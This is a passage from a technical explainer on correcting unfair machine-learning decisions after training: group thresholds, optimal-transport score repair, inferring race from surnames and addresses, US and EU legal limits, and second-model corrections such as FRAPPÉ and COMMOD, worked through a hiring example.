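As the threshold falls, each group's point traces a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), called its ROC curve. Equal opportunity requires two points at the same height, and if the curves are continuous, one fixed threshold per group is always enough. Equalized odds requires the same point on both curves, which may not cross at a useful point. If they don't, Hardt and colleagues give a group two thresholds. The employer accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one and draws lots only for those in between, so the strongest applicants no longer risk rejection by lottery.

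They tested these rules on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed that a lender profits from a loan if the borrower's chance of avoiding default is above 82%. The table gives the lender's profit as a share of what it could earn with the most profitable threshold for each group.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
| --- | --- |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
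| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds cost the lender far more than equal opportunity did, because the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the one whose defaults the score predicted worst. The lender also lent more cautiously, so creditworthy people in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this cost because it falls on the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better data on the groups it predicts badly. Better data would also help in the hiring example. If it raised B's true positive rate from 0.60 to 0.70 at the same false positive rate, the common point would move to about (0.18, 0.73), and A would keep 436 qualified acceptances instead of 375. Until the data improve, though, part of the loss falls on qualified applicants from A. Hardt and colleagues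 recommend correcting a model only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a *minimum rate constraint*, which sets a floor that every group must reach. Lowering A's true positive rate does nothing to bring B up to a floor of 0.80, so the constraint gives no reason to level down. On the Adult data, they gradually raised the minimum share of each group that a model had to classify as high earners. The share for women rose until it matched the share for men, and then both rose together. Accuracy is usually lower than under an equality constraint with the same gap. In the hiring example, a floor of 0.80 gives 69.5% accuracy with yes/no answers, as calculated earlier, and 80% with the favourable scores. Someone also has to choose the floor, and Mittelstadt and colleagues think people should debate that choice openly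 instead of basing it on mathematical convenience.

Operators can use ready-made threshold tools. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of patients who leave treatment for opioid addiction, describes one called the Threshold Optimizer. It searches for the thresholds that meet a chosen criterion with the fewest errors, and mixes thresholds at random if fixed ones can't. The study suggests it may suit clinics with few resources because it requires no retraining. Another approach, reject-option post-processing, changes decisions only for people whose scores fall in a band around the threshold. Benítez-Peña and colleagues note that it can also correct inconsistent decisions about similar people within that band.

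### Giving every group the same distribution of scores

A threshold applies to only one decision, so an employer that uses the score in several ways, or expects to move the threshold, may want demographic parity at every threshold. This requires the scores to have the same distribution in each group.

*Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) sets out three steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of the model's scores in each group.
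2. Find one common distribution that is as close as possible to all of them.
3. Move each group's scores to the common distribution with the smallest possible changes.

The third step is an *optimal transport* problem, the general problem of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. When the cost is the squared change in the score, the cheapest way is to keep everyone in a group in the same order. With two groups of equal size, an applicant who ranks above 70% of their own group therefore gets

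new score = ½ × (A's score at that rank) + ½ × (B's score at that rank).

If those scores are 0.70 in A and 0.50 in B, both applicants get 0.60. The resulting common distribution is the *Wasserstein barycentre* of the two originals, a kind of average.

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) proves that this correction gives the lowest mean squared error of any fair correction if the original score is the true expected outcome. Changing such a score raises the error by exactly the average squared change, so the best fair score is the one with the smallest average squared change. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020) calculates the exact increase in error. If B's scores have the same distribution as A's but lie 0.2 lower, every score changes by 0.1 and the mean squared error rises by 0.01.

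*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* proves that the correction produces demographic parity for any base model. But the correction keeps the order within each group, so a qualified applicant from B whom the model ranked below unqualified ones from the same group stays below them. Like any method that enforces demographic parity, it also disadvantages the group with more qualified members.

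### One rule for several criteria

Xian and Zhao show that the best fair decisions for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all have the same form. For each possible decision, the employer calculates the chance that it is wrong, adds an amount that depends on the applicant's group, and picks the decision with the lower total.

Suppose the employer wants demographic parity and the surcharge for accepting someone is 0.1 in A and -0.1 in B. An applicant from A with a score of 0.52 has a 48% chance of being unqualified, so the expected loss is 0.48 + 0.1 = 0.58 from accepting and 0.52 from rejecting, and the employer rejects. For an applicant from B with the same score, the expected loss from accepting is 0.48 - 0.1 = 0.38, so the employer accepts. This is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B.

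The surcharges come from a linear programme that minimises errors subject to the permitted gap. Each limit in such a programme has a dual value, which measures how much loosening that limit slightly would reduce the errors. Xian and Zhao turn these dual values into surcharges. For equalized odds, the surcharge also depends on how likely the applicant is to be qualified, because the rates must match separately among qualified and unqualified people. The method adds a tiny random number to the scores to break ties. If the model predicts one group better at every threshold, the equalized-odds formula levels that group down by magnifying this noise until its error rates match the other's.

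The rule is provably optimal if the score is each applicant's true chance of being qualified, the group probabilities are correct and ties have been broken. If the group probabilities are correct but the score is off by 0.03 on average, the error rate is at most 6 percentage points above the best achievable, and the fairness gap stays within its limit. If the group probabilities are wrong, the gap can exceed the limit, and the possible loss of accuracy grows as the limit gets stricter.

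Knowing everyone's group removes this second problem for demographic parity but not for equalized odds. Equalized odds uses groups such as "qualified in A" and "unqualified in A", and the employer doesn't know who is qualified when it decides. The method uses the score to estimate the probability that each person is qualified, so a score that is too low for B distorts the correction as well as the decisions. Xian and Zhao prove that the estimated probabilities don't need to be right for every individual, as long as they are right on average among people with the same predictions. They therefore recommend first calibrating the probabilities on labelled data.

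In their experiments, setting the permitted gap very low didn't always reduce the gap for new people, and accuracy dropped faster. An employer that later changes its acceptance rate also has to repeat the whole calculation, because moving the threshold on the corrected score doesn't preserve fairness.

### Keeping the score calibrated

None of these corrections is designed to keep the score calibrated, which matters if a recruiter reads 0.6 as a 60% chance of being qualified. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) proposes *calibrated equalized odds*, which keeps calibration but equalises only one kind of error.

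A short calculation shows why both kinds can't be equal, as Kleinberg and colleagues proved. In place of the two error rates, take the average score of unqualified applicants, u, and the average shortfall of qualified applicants from a perfect score of 1, v. If a share p of the group is qualified and the score is calibrated, the group's average score must be p. Therefore

p(1 - v) + (1 - p)u = p, which gives u = v × p/(1 - p).

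For group A, u must be 1.5 times v, and for group B it must be two thirds of v. The two groups can therefore have the same u and the same v only if both are zero, which would require a perfect score.

The method equalises one error rate between the groups by picking random members of the group with the smaller error and replacing their scores with the group's average, p. The scores stay calibrated because, on average, 60% of a random sample of group A is qualified. However, the employer discards what it knew about those people.

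In the hiring example, this correction can leave the group it was meant to help worse off. As calibrated scores, the model's answers are 0.857 for accepted and 0.273 for rejected applicants in A, and 0.80 and 0.229 in B. Qualified applicants then average 0.74 in A and 0.57 in B. The employer can't lower A's average to B's, because even replacing every score in A with 0.6 would leave A's qualified applicants at 0.6. It can equalise the averages for unqualified applicants, but only by replacing about 91% of the scores in B with 0.4, which would lower the average for B's qualified applicants from 0.57 to 0.42. A more informative score for B would make it possible to equalise the averages for qualified applicants.

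Employers who want equal precision across groups need a different method, because applying a threshold to a calibrated score doesn't generally produce predictive parity. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives an exact solution for scores with finitely many values. Its randomised rule equalises both precision and the share of rejected applicants who are qualified, and no other rule that equalises both makes fewer errors.

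### What the guarantees cover

The worked solution achieves equalized odds exactly for the 2,000 applicants whose outcomes were used to calculate it. Error rates may differ for new applicants, even from the same population. With 400 qualified applicants in B, the estimated true positive rate of 0.60 is accurate only to within about 5 percentage points. If the real rate is 0.55, accepting 6.25% of B's rejected applicants raises it to 0.578, still nearly 5 percentage points below A's 0.625. If the labels are wrong, the correction equalises the wrong rates, however large the sample.

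*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for how many people are enough to distinguish a model with no gap from one with a gap of a given size. For a 10-point gap, 95% confidence and the hiring example's mix of applicants, the formula gives about 52,000. This is a worst-case bound, and an ordinary statistical calculation suggests that 2,000 would usually be enough. The general pattern is more useful than the exact number. Halving the gap one wants to detect quadruples the number of people needed, and that number depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label, such as qualified members of B.

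How close a corrected model comes to the best fair model depends on the score. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is an applicant's true chance of being qualified, given everything known about them, no fair model can beat the best correction of it. An imperfect score adds a loss of at most 2√2 × d, where d is the largest difference between the share of people above a threshold under the actual score and the share under the ideal one, across all thresholds and all combinations of group and label. If d is 0.02, the corrected model's error rate is at most 5.7 percentage points above that of the best fair model.

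The result can be far worse when the model outputs only decisions. Woodworth and colleagues construct a case in which group membership predicts the label slightly better than a test result does. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified, group membership matches the label 95% of the time, the test matches it 90% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. A classifier trained to make as few errors as possible ignores the test, so it accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The correction receives only the group and a decision that repeats the group, so it cannot tell people within a group apart. To satisfy equalized odds, it must treat everyone alike, which is right 50% of the time. A classifier that used only the test would also satisfy equalized odds and would be right 90% of the time.

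A model that outputs a score can also lose information if its designers restrict it, for example to a few features. Real networks rarely lose this much. Xian and Zhao cite a benchmark by Cruz and Hardt in which corrected models did better than models retrained for fairness. But a correction can't restore information that the model has dropped, so an employer negotiating with a software vendor should ask for scores as well as decisions.

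Woodworth and colleagues recommend combining retraining with correction. Their procedure trains a model under a loose fairness constraint on half of the data, then uses the other half to correct the remaining gap. They prove that correcting a yes/no classifier lowers its accuracy by at most the size of the gap, so a model that retraining has brought to within 3 points loses at most a further 3 points of accuracy. The amount of data needed to guarantee a small final gap doesn't grow with the complexity of the model, because the correction sets only four probabilities. The training step is computationally infeasible for most useful kinds of model, so an engineer would have to use an approximate method, such as a penalty or the reductions game.

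## When the protected attribute cannot be used at decision time

Group-specific thresholds work only if the employer knows each applicant's group when it decides. Applicants may have declined to say, the software may have no field for it, or the law may forbid asking. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of US credit card and car loan companies, which must show that they don't discriminate by race but generally can't ask applicants their race.

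An operator can use the protected attribute to measure a bias, to fit a correction or to decide a case. Measuring the gaps in the hiring example requires knowing only which group each past applicant belonged to. Retraining and concept erasure use the attribute only to fit the correction. Thresholds and lotteries use it to decide each case, so an employer that lacks it has to estimate it or choose another correction.

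### A threshold weighted by probability

The surcharge method of Xian and Zhao has a version that runs without the attribute. A second predictor estimates from the application how likely the applicant is to belong to each group, and the threshold becomes the average of the group thresholds, weighted by those probabilities. With thresholds of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, an applicant who has a 70% chance of belonging to B faces a threshold of

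0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.48.

*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) points out that knowing the group is then a special case in which the probabilities are 0 or 1. For equalized odds, the predictor has to estimate group and qualification together, for example the probability that someone is both qualified and in group B.

This correction works only if applications contain proxies for group membership. Without them, everyone in the hiring example would have a 50% chance of belonging to B and face the same threshold of 0.50, so the selection gap would remain.

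Xian and Zhao prove that errors in the probabilities can push the gap past the permitted limit by at most

2 × average error in a group's probabilities / that group's share of applicants,

taking whichever group gives the largest value. In the hiring example, an average error of 0.05 could add up to 20 percentage points to the selection gap. For equalized odds, the smallest groups, such as B's qualified members, make up only 20% of applicants, and the bound rises to 50 points. These are worst cases, and calibrating the probabilities first can remove the excess. But that requires a sample with recorded groups. In most of their tests, predictors that knew the attribute could reach smaller gaps than predictors that had to guess it.

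In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) adapt the approach to commercial language models whose weights are secret. They ask the model to predict the outcome, then ask questions such as what someone's race is, given an income above $50,000. They record the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, calibrate them on labelled examples and train a small fair classifier on the result. The method did well on five datasets, especially with few labelled examples. But an employer that adopted it would be asking a language model to guess every applicant's race, which may be hard to defend even if the guesses help narrow a gap.

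### Race inferred from names and addresses

US regulators and lenders have often estimated race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname, s, with the share of each racial group, r, that lives in a given area, g:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the same product summed over all groups).

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, and that an area is home to 3% of B's members and 1% of A's. Multiplying the percentages for each group gives 0.018 for B and 0.004 for A, so someone with that surname in that area has an 82% chance of belonging to B. This method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), assumes that surname and address are independent within each group, which fails when relatives live near one another. BISG got 15.1% of people wrong on Florida voter records, according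 to figures that *STRATA* (2025) cites.

If errors in the recorded group were random, they would make a gap look smaller. In the hiring example, recording the wrong group for 20% of applicants would shrink the apparent gap in selection rates from 26 points to 15.6 (50.8% versus 35.2%). *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that the same mixing of groups affects regressions that use inferred race, even when the inference is accurate for most people.

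Errors in guessing race from addresses aren't random, though, because addresses also predict income. Chen and colleagues imagine a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 members of the advantaged race and 30 of the disadvantaged one, and the poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The lender therefore approves 70% of the advantaged race and 30% of the disadvantaged one, a true gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority race of their neighbourhood measures a gap of 100 points.

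Chen and colleagues propose counting each person fractionally instead, so that a resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of the advantaged race and 0.3 of the other. This gives the correct 40 points, but only because the lender treats neighbours of different races alike. Suppose it instead approves 60% of the advantaged race and 40% of the disadvantaged one in both neighbourhoods. The true gap is then 20 points, but the fractional method measures only 3.2.

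On about 17 million mortgage applications, using proxies to assign each person to one race overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while fractional counting understated them. Requiring 90% certainty before assigning a race excluded 63% of applicants and made the overstatement worse. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxies alone generally can't identify the true gap. An honest audit would therefore report the range of gaps consistent with the data. If that range includes zero, the operator may suspect a bias but hasn't yet established one.

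### A correction fitted to the wrong groups

Sometimes the employer knows the groups of new applicants but has only unreliable records for past ones. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, study this case for the equalized-odds lottery. They prove that fitting it to imperfect records never increases either gap in error rates if two conditions hold:

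- Among people with the same group and the same true label, errors in the recorded group are unrelated to the model's decisions.
- For each label, the two groups' rates of wrong records add up to no more than 100%, and neither reaches 100%.

In the hiring example, suppose 20% of the past records, chosen at random, list the wrong group. The measured gaps are then smaller than the real ones, so the lottery corrects too little. It keeps about 87% of A's acceptances instead of 78%, and accepts 4% of B's rejected applicants instead of 6.25%. Between the actual groups, the gap in true positive rates falls from 20 points to 7.7 (69.3% for A and 61.6% for B), and the gap in false positive rates falls from 10 points to 3.7. Accuracy is 75.6%, compared with 73.4% for the full correction.

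If either condition fails, the correction can make the bias worse. The first condition is doubtful when the group estimate and the model both use the applicant's address. It is more plausible when the group estimate predicts race from surnames and the model uses only income.

### How a blind model can penalise atypical members

Like a retrained network, the correction model in *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) runs without the attribute, taking only the application and its score as inputs. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that such blind models often still treat people differently by group.

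A blind model can infer a person's group if the application reveals it exactly, and can then apply any group-specific rule. Lipton and colleagues think such a model should be as legally suspect as one that receives the attribute directly. If the application reveals the group only partly, the model favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

They demonstrate this with invented hiring data in which past decisions depended only on experience. On average, men had more experience and women had longer hair. A blind model trained to equalise hiring rates gave weight to hair length. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected.

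The effect was milder in a test on real applications to a master's programme. Lipton and colleagues added a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to "reject", then trained a blind model with a fairness constraint. The constraint turned 43 acceptances into rejections, and five of those applicants were women whose other features looked typical of men.

The same thing happens with probability-weighted thresholds. A member of B whose application suggests only a 10% chance of belonging to B gets a threshold of 0.54, while a member of A whose application suggests a 90% chance of belonging to B gets 0.46. If both score 0.50, the correction accepts the applicant from A and rejects the one from B.

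Lipton and colleagues also prove that a blind rule, which does not use the protected attribute at decision time, is less accurate than group thresholds with the same selection rates unless it makes the same decisions. Once each group's selection rate is fixed, the most accurate choice is to accept the members of each group who are most likely to be qualified, and group thresholds do this. In the admissions data, women's selection rate was 71.4% of men's before any correction. The blind method raised this to at most 77.6%. Group thresholds raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with less than a 1% drop in accuracy.

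The proof covers selection rates and false positive rates, and assumes the employer knows each applicant's true chance of being qualified. Lipton and colleagues say their results don't directly apply to equal opportunity. The experiments used one blind method, so the size of the loss may differ for others. But the harm to atypical members doesn't depend on that method, since any blind model that closes a gap in selection rates has to use features that differ between the groups. Those features may include legitimate qualifications, but a parity constraint doesn't restrict the model to them.

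### Cancelling the attribute's influence

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, give up parity as the aim. They want to remove the attribute's own influence on the decision while leaving the influence of every other feature as it was. Their main method has three steps:

1. Train a model with the protected attribute as an input, so that the attribute absorbs any direct discrimination in the labels.
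2. For each new applicant, calculate the score once for every possible value of the attribute, leaving the other features unchanged.
3. Average these scores, weighting each value by its share of the population.

If the model would score an applicant 0.62 as a member of A and 0.52 as a member of B, and the groups are equally large, the applicant gets the average, 0.57, whichever group they belong to. The employer needs the attribute for training but not for the decision.

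Deleting the protected attribute before training can lead the model to use a correlated variable in its place. In Grabowicz and colleagues' example, clerks set interest rates as a base rate minus the applicant's salary minus a term for race, with all variables suitably scaled. A model trained without race learns to subtract a term for neighbourhood wealth instead, in proportion to the correlation between neighbourhood wealth and race. By contrast, the averaging method keeps the original weight on salary, gives the neighbourhood no weight and replaces the race term with a constant.

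On three real datasets, covering reoffending, credit and income, the method preserved the influence of the features most correlated with the protected attribute. Most of the competing methods came closer to demographic parity but were significantly less accurate, and they either used the protected attribute or changed the weight of a correlated feature. All the models were logistic regressions. *CAFP* (2026) applies similar averaging to a trained black-box model that takes the attribute as an input.

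The method leaves in place any discrimination that has already shaped the other features. If unfair pay lowered an applicant's salary, the lender has to correct the salary first. The method also assumes that the model can separate the attribute from everything else, which is hard when a neural network reads whole applications. Isley and colleagues tried the closest equivalent for text, which was to average the scores of male-presenting and female-presenting versions of each application. Averaging guarantees zero audit bias, but it also removed the original model's advantage for women without supplying the missing features that probably explained that advantage. The averaged model admitted substantially fewer women and a less academically prepared class than a model based on named criteria did.

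### What the law allows

Applying different decision rules to different groups is the riskiest use of the attribute under US employment law. Since 1991, section 703(l) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a model's score counts as a test, group-specific thresholds and lotteries for hiring come very close to what the section prohibits.

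Remedies that use the attribute only for fitting are easier to defend, but lawyers disagree by how much. Lipton and colleagues see some support for them in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city for throwing out promotion exam results because of their racial pattern. On this reading, an employer may design a fair test in advance but not change the results afterwards. Isley and colleagues warn that erasing group information from a representation might itself be illegal "balancing", because it pushes decisions towards demographic parity. They also think a deployed admissions model probably can't legally take gender as an input.

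Title VII also prohibits disparate impact, meaning practices that disproportionately exclude a group without a job-related justification. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give these cases low priority, but it can't repeal the statute, so applicants can still sue. Since January 2026, Illinois has also barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Address-based estimates of race are therefore especially risky there if they influence decisions.

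The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B generally bar lenders from collecting applicants' race outside mortgage lending, though lenders may invite applicants to state it voluntarily for compliance checks. Mortgage lenders must collect and report it. Regulators have used inferred race to measure gaps, including in the 2013 case against Ally Bank, but lenders may not use it in credit decisions. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which would weaken the legal reason to look for such gaps. Insurance regulators, by contrast, have moved toward testing for them. Xin and colleagues report that Colorado's draft testing rules and New York's guidance both consider using inferred race to test insurers' models.

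Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly allows providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring and credit-scoring systems, to use some sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. Providers must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, document why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission makes measurement, retraining and erasure easier, but it is poorly suited to group thresholds, which need the attribute for every new applicant indefinitely.

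The permission in Article 10(5) covers the special categories of data in EU privacy law, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Ordinary privacy rules apply to sex and age, which aren't special categories. Inferring ethnicity from a surname doesn't avoid the restrictions, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal sensitive information can count as sensitive. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 10(5) is a sufficient legal basis or the provider also needs one under privacy law.

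An employer that only rents its software is a "deployer", not a provider, so Article 10(5) as adopted doesn't cover it. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would extend the permission to deployers and to other AI systems. It would also postpone the high-risk rules for hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. An operator should check the text in force before relying on either the European or the American proposal.

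## Correcting the score with a second model

Another way to correct scores without knowing each applicant's group is to use a second model to estimate, from the application, how much group membership contributed to the score. The employer then subtracts that contribution and leaves the original model unchanged. Training the second model still requires data on past applicants whose groups were recorded.

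### A second model used only in training

An earlier method used a second model against a different kind of bias. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, wanted to stop models from relying on superficial patterns in their training data. For example, a model that answers questions about photos may learn to answer "tennis" whenever a question starts with "What sport", whatever the photo shows. Their method has two steps:

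1. Train a bias-only model that sees only the suspect pattern, such as the first words of the question.
2. Train the main model in combination with it. For each possible answer, multiply the two models' probabilities, rescale the results to add up to 1 and calculate the loss on them. Update only the main model.

The main model then works alone. In the hiring example, a bias-only model that uses only the group would give everyone in A a 60% chance of being qualified, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If a strong applicant from A has a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1, the main model needs to contribute only odds of 6 to 1, a score of 0.857. For a similar applicant from B, the bias-only model contributes odds of 2 to 3, and multiplying these by the same 6 to 1 from the main model gives 4 to 1, or 80%. The main model doesn't need to learn the difference between the groups, because the bias-only model already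 supplies it.

This reasoning assumes that, once the correct answer is known, the pattern and the rest of the input are independent. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding an artificial clue to a language task, along with a marker that revealed when the clue was random. The main model used the marker to cancel out the bias-only model. When the clue was random, the main model gave the answer suggested by the clue an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it a third. Letting the main model set the weight of the bias-only model solved this problem, but on other tasks it set the weight near zero and could then learn the pattern. A further penalty discouraged weights near zero.

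On photo questions whose typical answers differed between training and testing, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.7% with the adjustable weight, and to 52.1% when the penalty was added. The penalty was tuned on the test questions, so the 52.1% is probably too high. The method usually lowered performance on ordinary data, where the pattern still helped. An employer would face the same problem if A really has more qualified applicants, since that difference would persist among new ones. The method also requires retraining.

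### Subtracting the group's contribution

Zhang, Lu and Sang (2024), in *Inference-Time Rule Eraser*, use the second model only after the original model has been trained, to correct its output for every decision. They need only the original model's probabilities, so the method could work with rented software.

They start from Bayes' rule. For an application x, a possible outcome y (qualified or unqualified) and a group b, it gives

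p(y | x) = p(x | y, b) × p(y | b) / p(x | b).

The first factor measures how typical the application is of people in that group with that outcome. The second, p(y | b), is how common the outcome is among the group's training labels, and they treat this factor as the biased rule. They define a fair model as one that learned from data in which all k outcomes are equally common in every group, so that p(y | b) is always 1/k. The last factor is the same for every outcome and disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. The fair probability is therefore proportional to

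p(y | x) / p(y | b).

In practice, the employer subtracts log p(y | b) from the model's logit for each outcome, meaning its log-probability before rescaling, and then rescales.

The hiring model's selection rates, 56% for A and 30% for B, can serve as rough values of p(accept | b). An applicant from B with a score of 0.40 gets 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 for acceptance and 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for rejection. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a new score of 0.61. An applicant from A with a score of 0.60 gets 1.07 and 0.91, for a new score of 0.54. With a cut-off of 0.50, the correction has the same effect as setting thresholds of 0.56 for A and 0.30 for B on the original scores.

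### When the difference between groups is real

The theorem uses the rates in the training labels, and the selection rates here only stand in for them. If those labels were correct, the rates would be 60% and 40%, and both applicants would move to 0.50. But if the original scores were calibrated, the applicant from A had a 60% chance of being qualified and the applicant from B had a 40% chance. The correction discards this difference because it aims to remove every association between group and outcome as bias. Using the selection rates overcorrects further and ranks the applicant with the 40% chance first.

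The method can't separate label bias from a real difference either. If prejudiced managers had approved only 25% of B's applicants, subtracting that rate would remove both the effect of their prejudice and the real difference between the groups.

Whether this is a fault depends on the fairness criterion. If applications are equally informative about both groups, the corrected scores have the same distribution in A and B among qualified applicants, and also among unqualified ones. The scores then satisfy equalized odds at any cut-off, but not calibration or demographic parity. If applications reveal less about one group, the scores can fail equalized odds too.

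### Building the patch model

A software vendor's customers rarely know the rates in its training data, so Zhang, Lu and Sang estimate the biased rule from the model's outputs. They use a calibration set, a sample with recorded groups and true labels. They pair each person with people from the same group who have a different label, and average the model's log-probabilities across each pair. The evidence for and against being qualified should roughly cancel out, leaving the influence of the group.

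Suppose the model gives a qualified applicant from B a score of 0.80 and an unqualified one 0.10. Averaging the log-probabilities and rescaling gives an estimate of 0.40 for B. For A, scores of 0.90 and 0.20 give an estimate of 0.60. Subtracting each estimate from the corresponding scores, again using log-probabilities, and rescaling moves both qualified applicants to 0.857 and both unqualified ones to 0.143.

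New applicants have no labels, so the employer can't pair them this way. A small network called the patch model therefore learns to predict the paired results from the application alone. At decision time, the employer runs both models on the application and subtracts the patch model's log-probabilities from the original model's.

The paired results still contain some information about merit, because half of each average comes from the applicant's own score. If the qualified applicant from B had scored 0.90 instead of 0.80, the pair would have given 0.50 instead of 0.40. A patch model that learns this will subtract more from stronger applicants, which narrows their lead.

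### Results on faces and personal records

The tests measure bias as the difference in accuracy between groups, calculated for each true label and then averaged. The hiring model would score 15 points on this measure, because its true positive rates differ by 20 points and its false positive rates by 10. The table shows four of the tasks. Average accuracy gives equal weight to every combination of group and label, and lowest accuracy is the accuracy for the combination where the model does worst.

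| Task and protected attribute | Bias, points | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big nose in a photo, gender | 23.3 → 3.7 | 69.5% → 75.1% | 36.5% → 71.5% |
| Blond hair in a photo, gender | 22.1 → 6.2 | 82.4% → 91.5% | 46.1% → 85.6% |
| Law school records, race | 26.5 → 4.1 | 64.4% → 69.0% | 19.0% → 57.0% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 19.5 → 2.0 | 62.4% → 63.6% | 45.5% → 58.4% |

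These improvements are large, but the accuracy gains depend partly on the weighting. Counting every combination of group and label equally amounts to testing on a population in which the two are unrelated. The correction assumes the same population, so accuracy could fall on an employer's actual applicants.

On the big-nose task, the equalized-odds lottery of Hardt and colleagues left less bias, 1.5 points, but its average accuracy was only 65.0%, and it required knowing everyone's gender. With only about 160 calibration images, the patch model cut the bias by more than half, and a patch model trained on a different collection of face photos reduced it to 4.3 points. None of the tests used written applications, where the group's influence may be harder for a small patch model to learn.

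### Training a correction to close a chosen gap

The patch model learns to imitate a bias, and nothing in its training measures whether the corrected decisions meet a fairness criterion. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, train the second model on the criterion itself. They freeze the original model and add a correction:

new score = original score + T(x).

T is a small model that reads the application. For yes/no decisions, it adds to the log-odds, so a correction of 0.4 moves a score of 0.45 to 0.55. Training T lowers

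average change in the model's outputs + λ × gap.

The operator can use any gap that works as a penalty in retraining, including those for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The protected attribute can also be continuous, such as age. Training needs recorded groups only to compute the gap, and T doesn't need them at decision time.

This objective replaces the prediction error used in retraining with the change from the original model. In linear regression the two give the same result, because moving away from the best linear model raises the squared error by exactly the average squared change in its predictions. Ţifrea and colleagues prove the same equivalence for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in their experiments a linear correction on top of a three-layer network achieved about the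 same combinations of fairness and accuracy as retraining the whole network.

The correction was also much faster to train. Exploring the range of trade-offs on the Adult census data took 11.7 minutes, including training the original model, while the corresponding retraining method took 85.4 minutes. An operator who changes the criterion has to retrain only T.

FRAPPÉ's advantage over retraining grew when group membership was recorded for only a few people. Retraining then tended to overfit the fairness penalty, and stopping early to prevent this left the model too little time to learn the task. The retrained model struggled to beat a crude baseline that gave the favourable outcome to randomly chosen people. FRAPPÉ reached similarly small gaps between groups with much better accuracy, because the original model had already learned the task from everyone's data.

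T can use every feature in the application, including proxies. On the Adult data, its corrections were correlated with marital status and relationship even among people of the same gender. These features improve accuracy because they help predict income, but two people of the same gender can receive different corrections because one is married. Atypical members of the disadvantaged group may be harmed, as with the blind models Lipton and colleagues studied.

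### Few changes that people can inspect

A company that has paid experts to validate a model may not want a repair that changes many of its decisions. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, therefore look for explainable corrections that change few decisions. Their method, COMMOD, multiplies the original model's log-odds by a factor r(x) and converts the result back into a score. A factor of 1 leaves the score unchanged, and with a cut-off of 0.50 a decision changes only if the factor is negative.

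Training aims to lower the prediction error, keep r close to 1, make it hard for an adversary to predict the group from the new score, and keep the formula for r simple. COMMOD can target demographic parity or equalized odds, and it needs group membership only during training. The formula for r combines a few "concepts", each a weighted sum of a small number of features, so an expert can see what causes the changes.

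With a multiplicative correction, a factor of -1 turns a score of 0.40 into 0.60, but it also turns 0.05 into 0.95. The penalty on r is the same in both cases, so only the prediction error discourages reversing a confident rejection.

Di Gennaro and colleagues compared how many decisions different methods for demographic parity changed at similar levels of accuracy and fairness. In the fairest range on law school data, COMMOD changed 18% of decisions, FRAPPÉ 21% and adversarial retraining 28%. The differences were mostly larger on COMPAS, where COMMOD changed between 1% and 20% of decisions and FRAPPÉ between 18% and 28% in the four ranges with results for both methods. The original model was a logistic regression on both datasets, so it is unclear whether COMMOD's advantage would hold for a large neural network.

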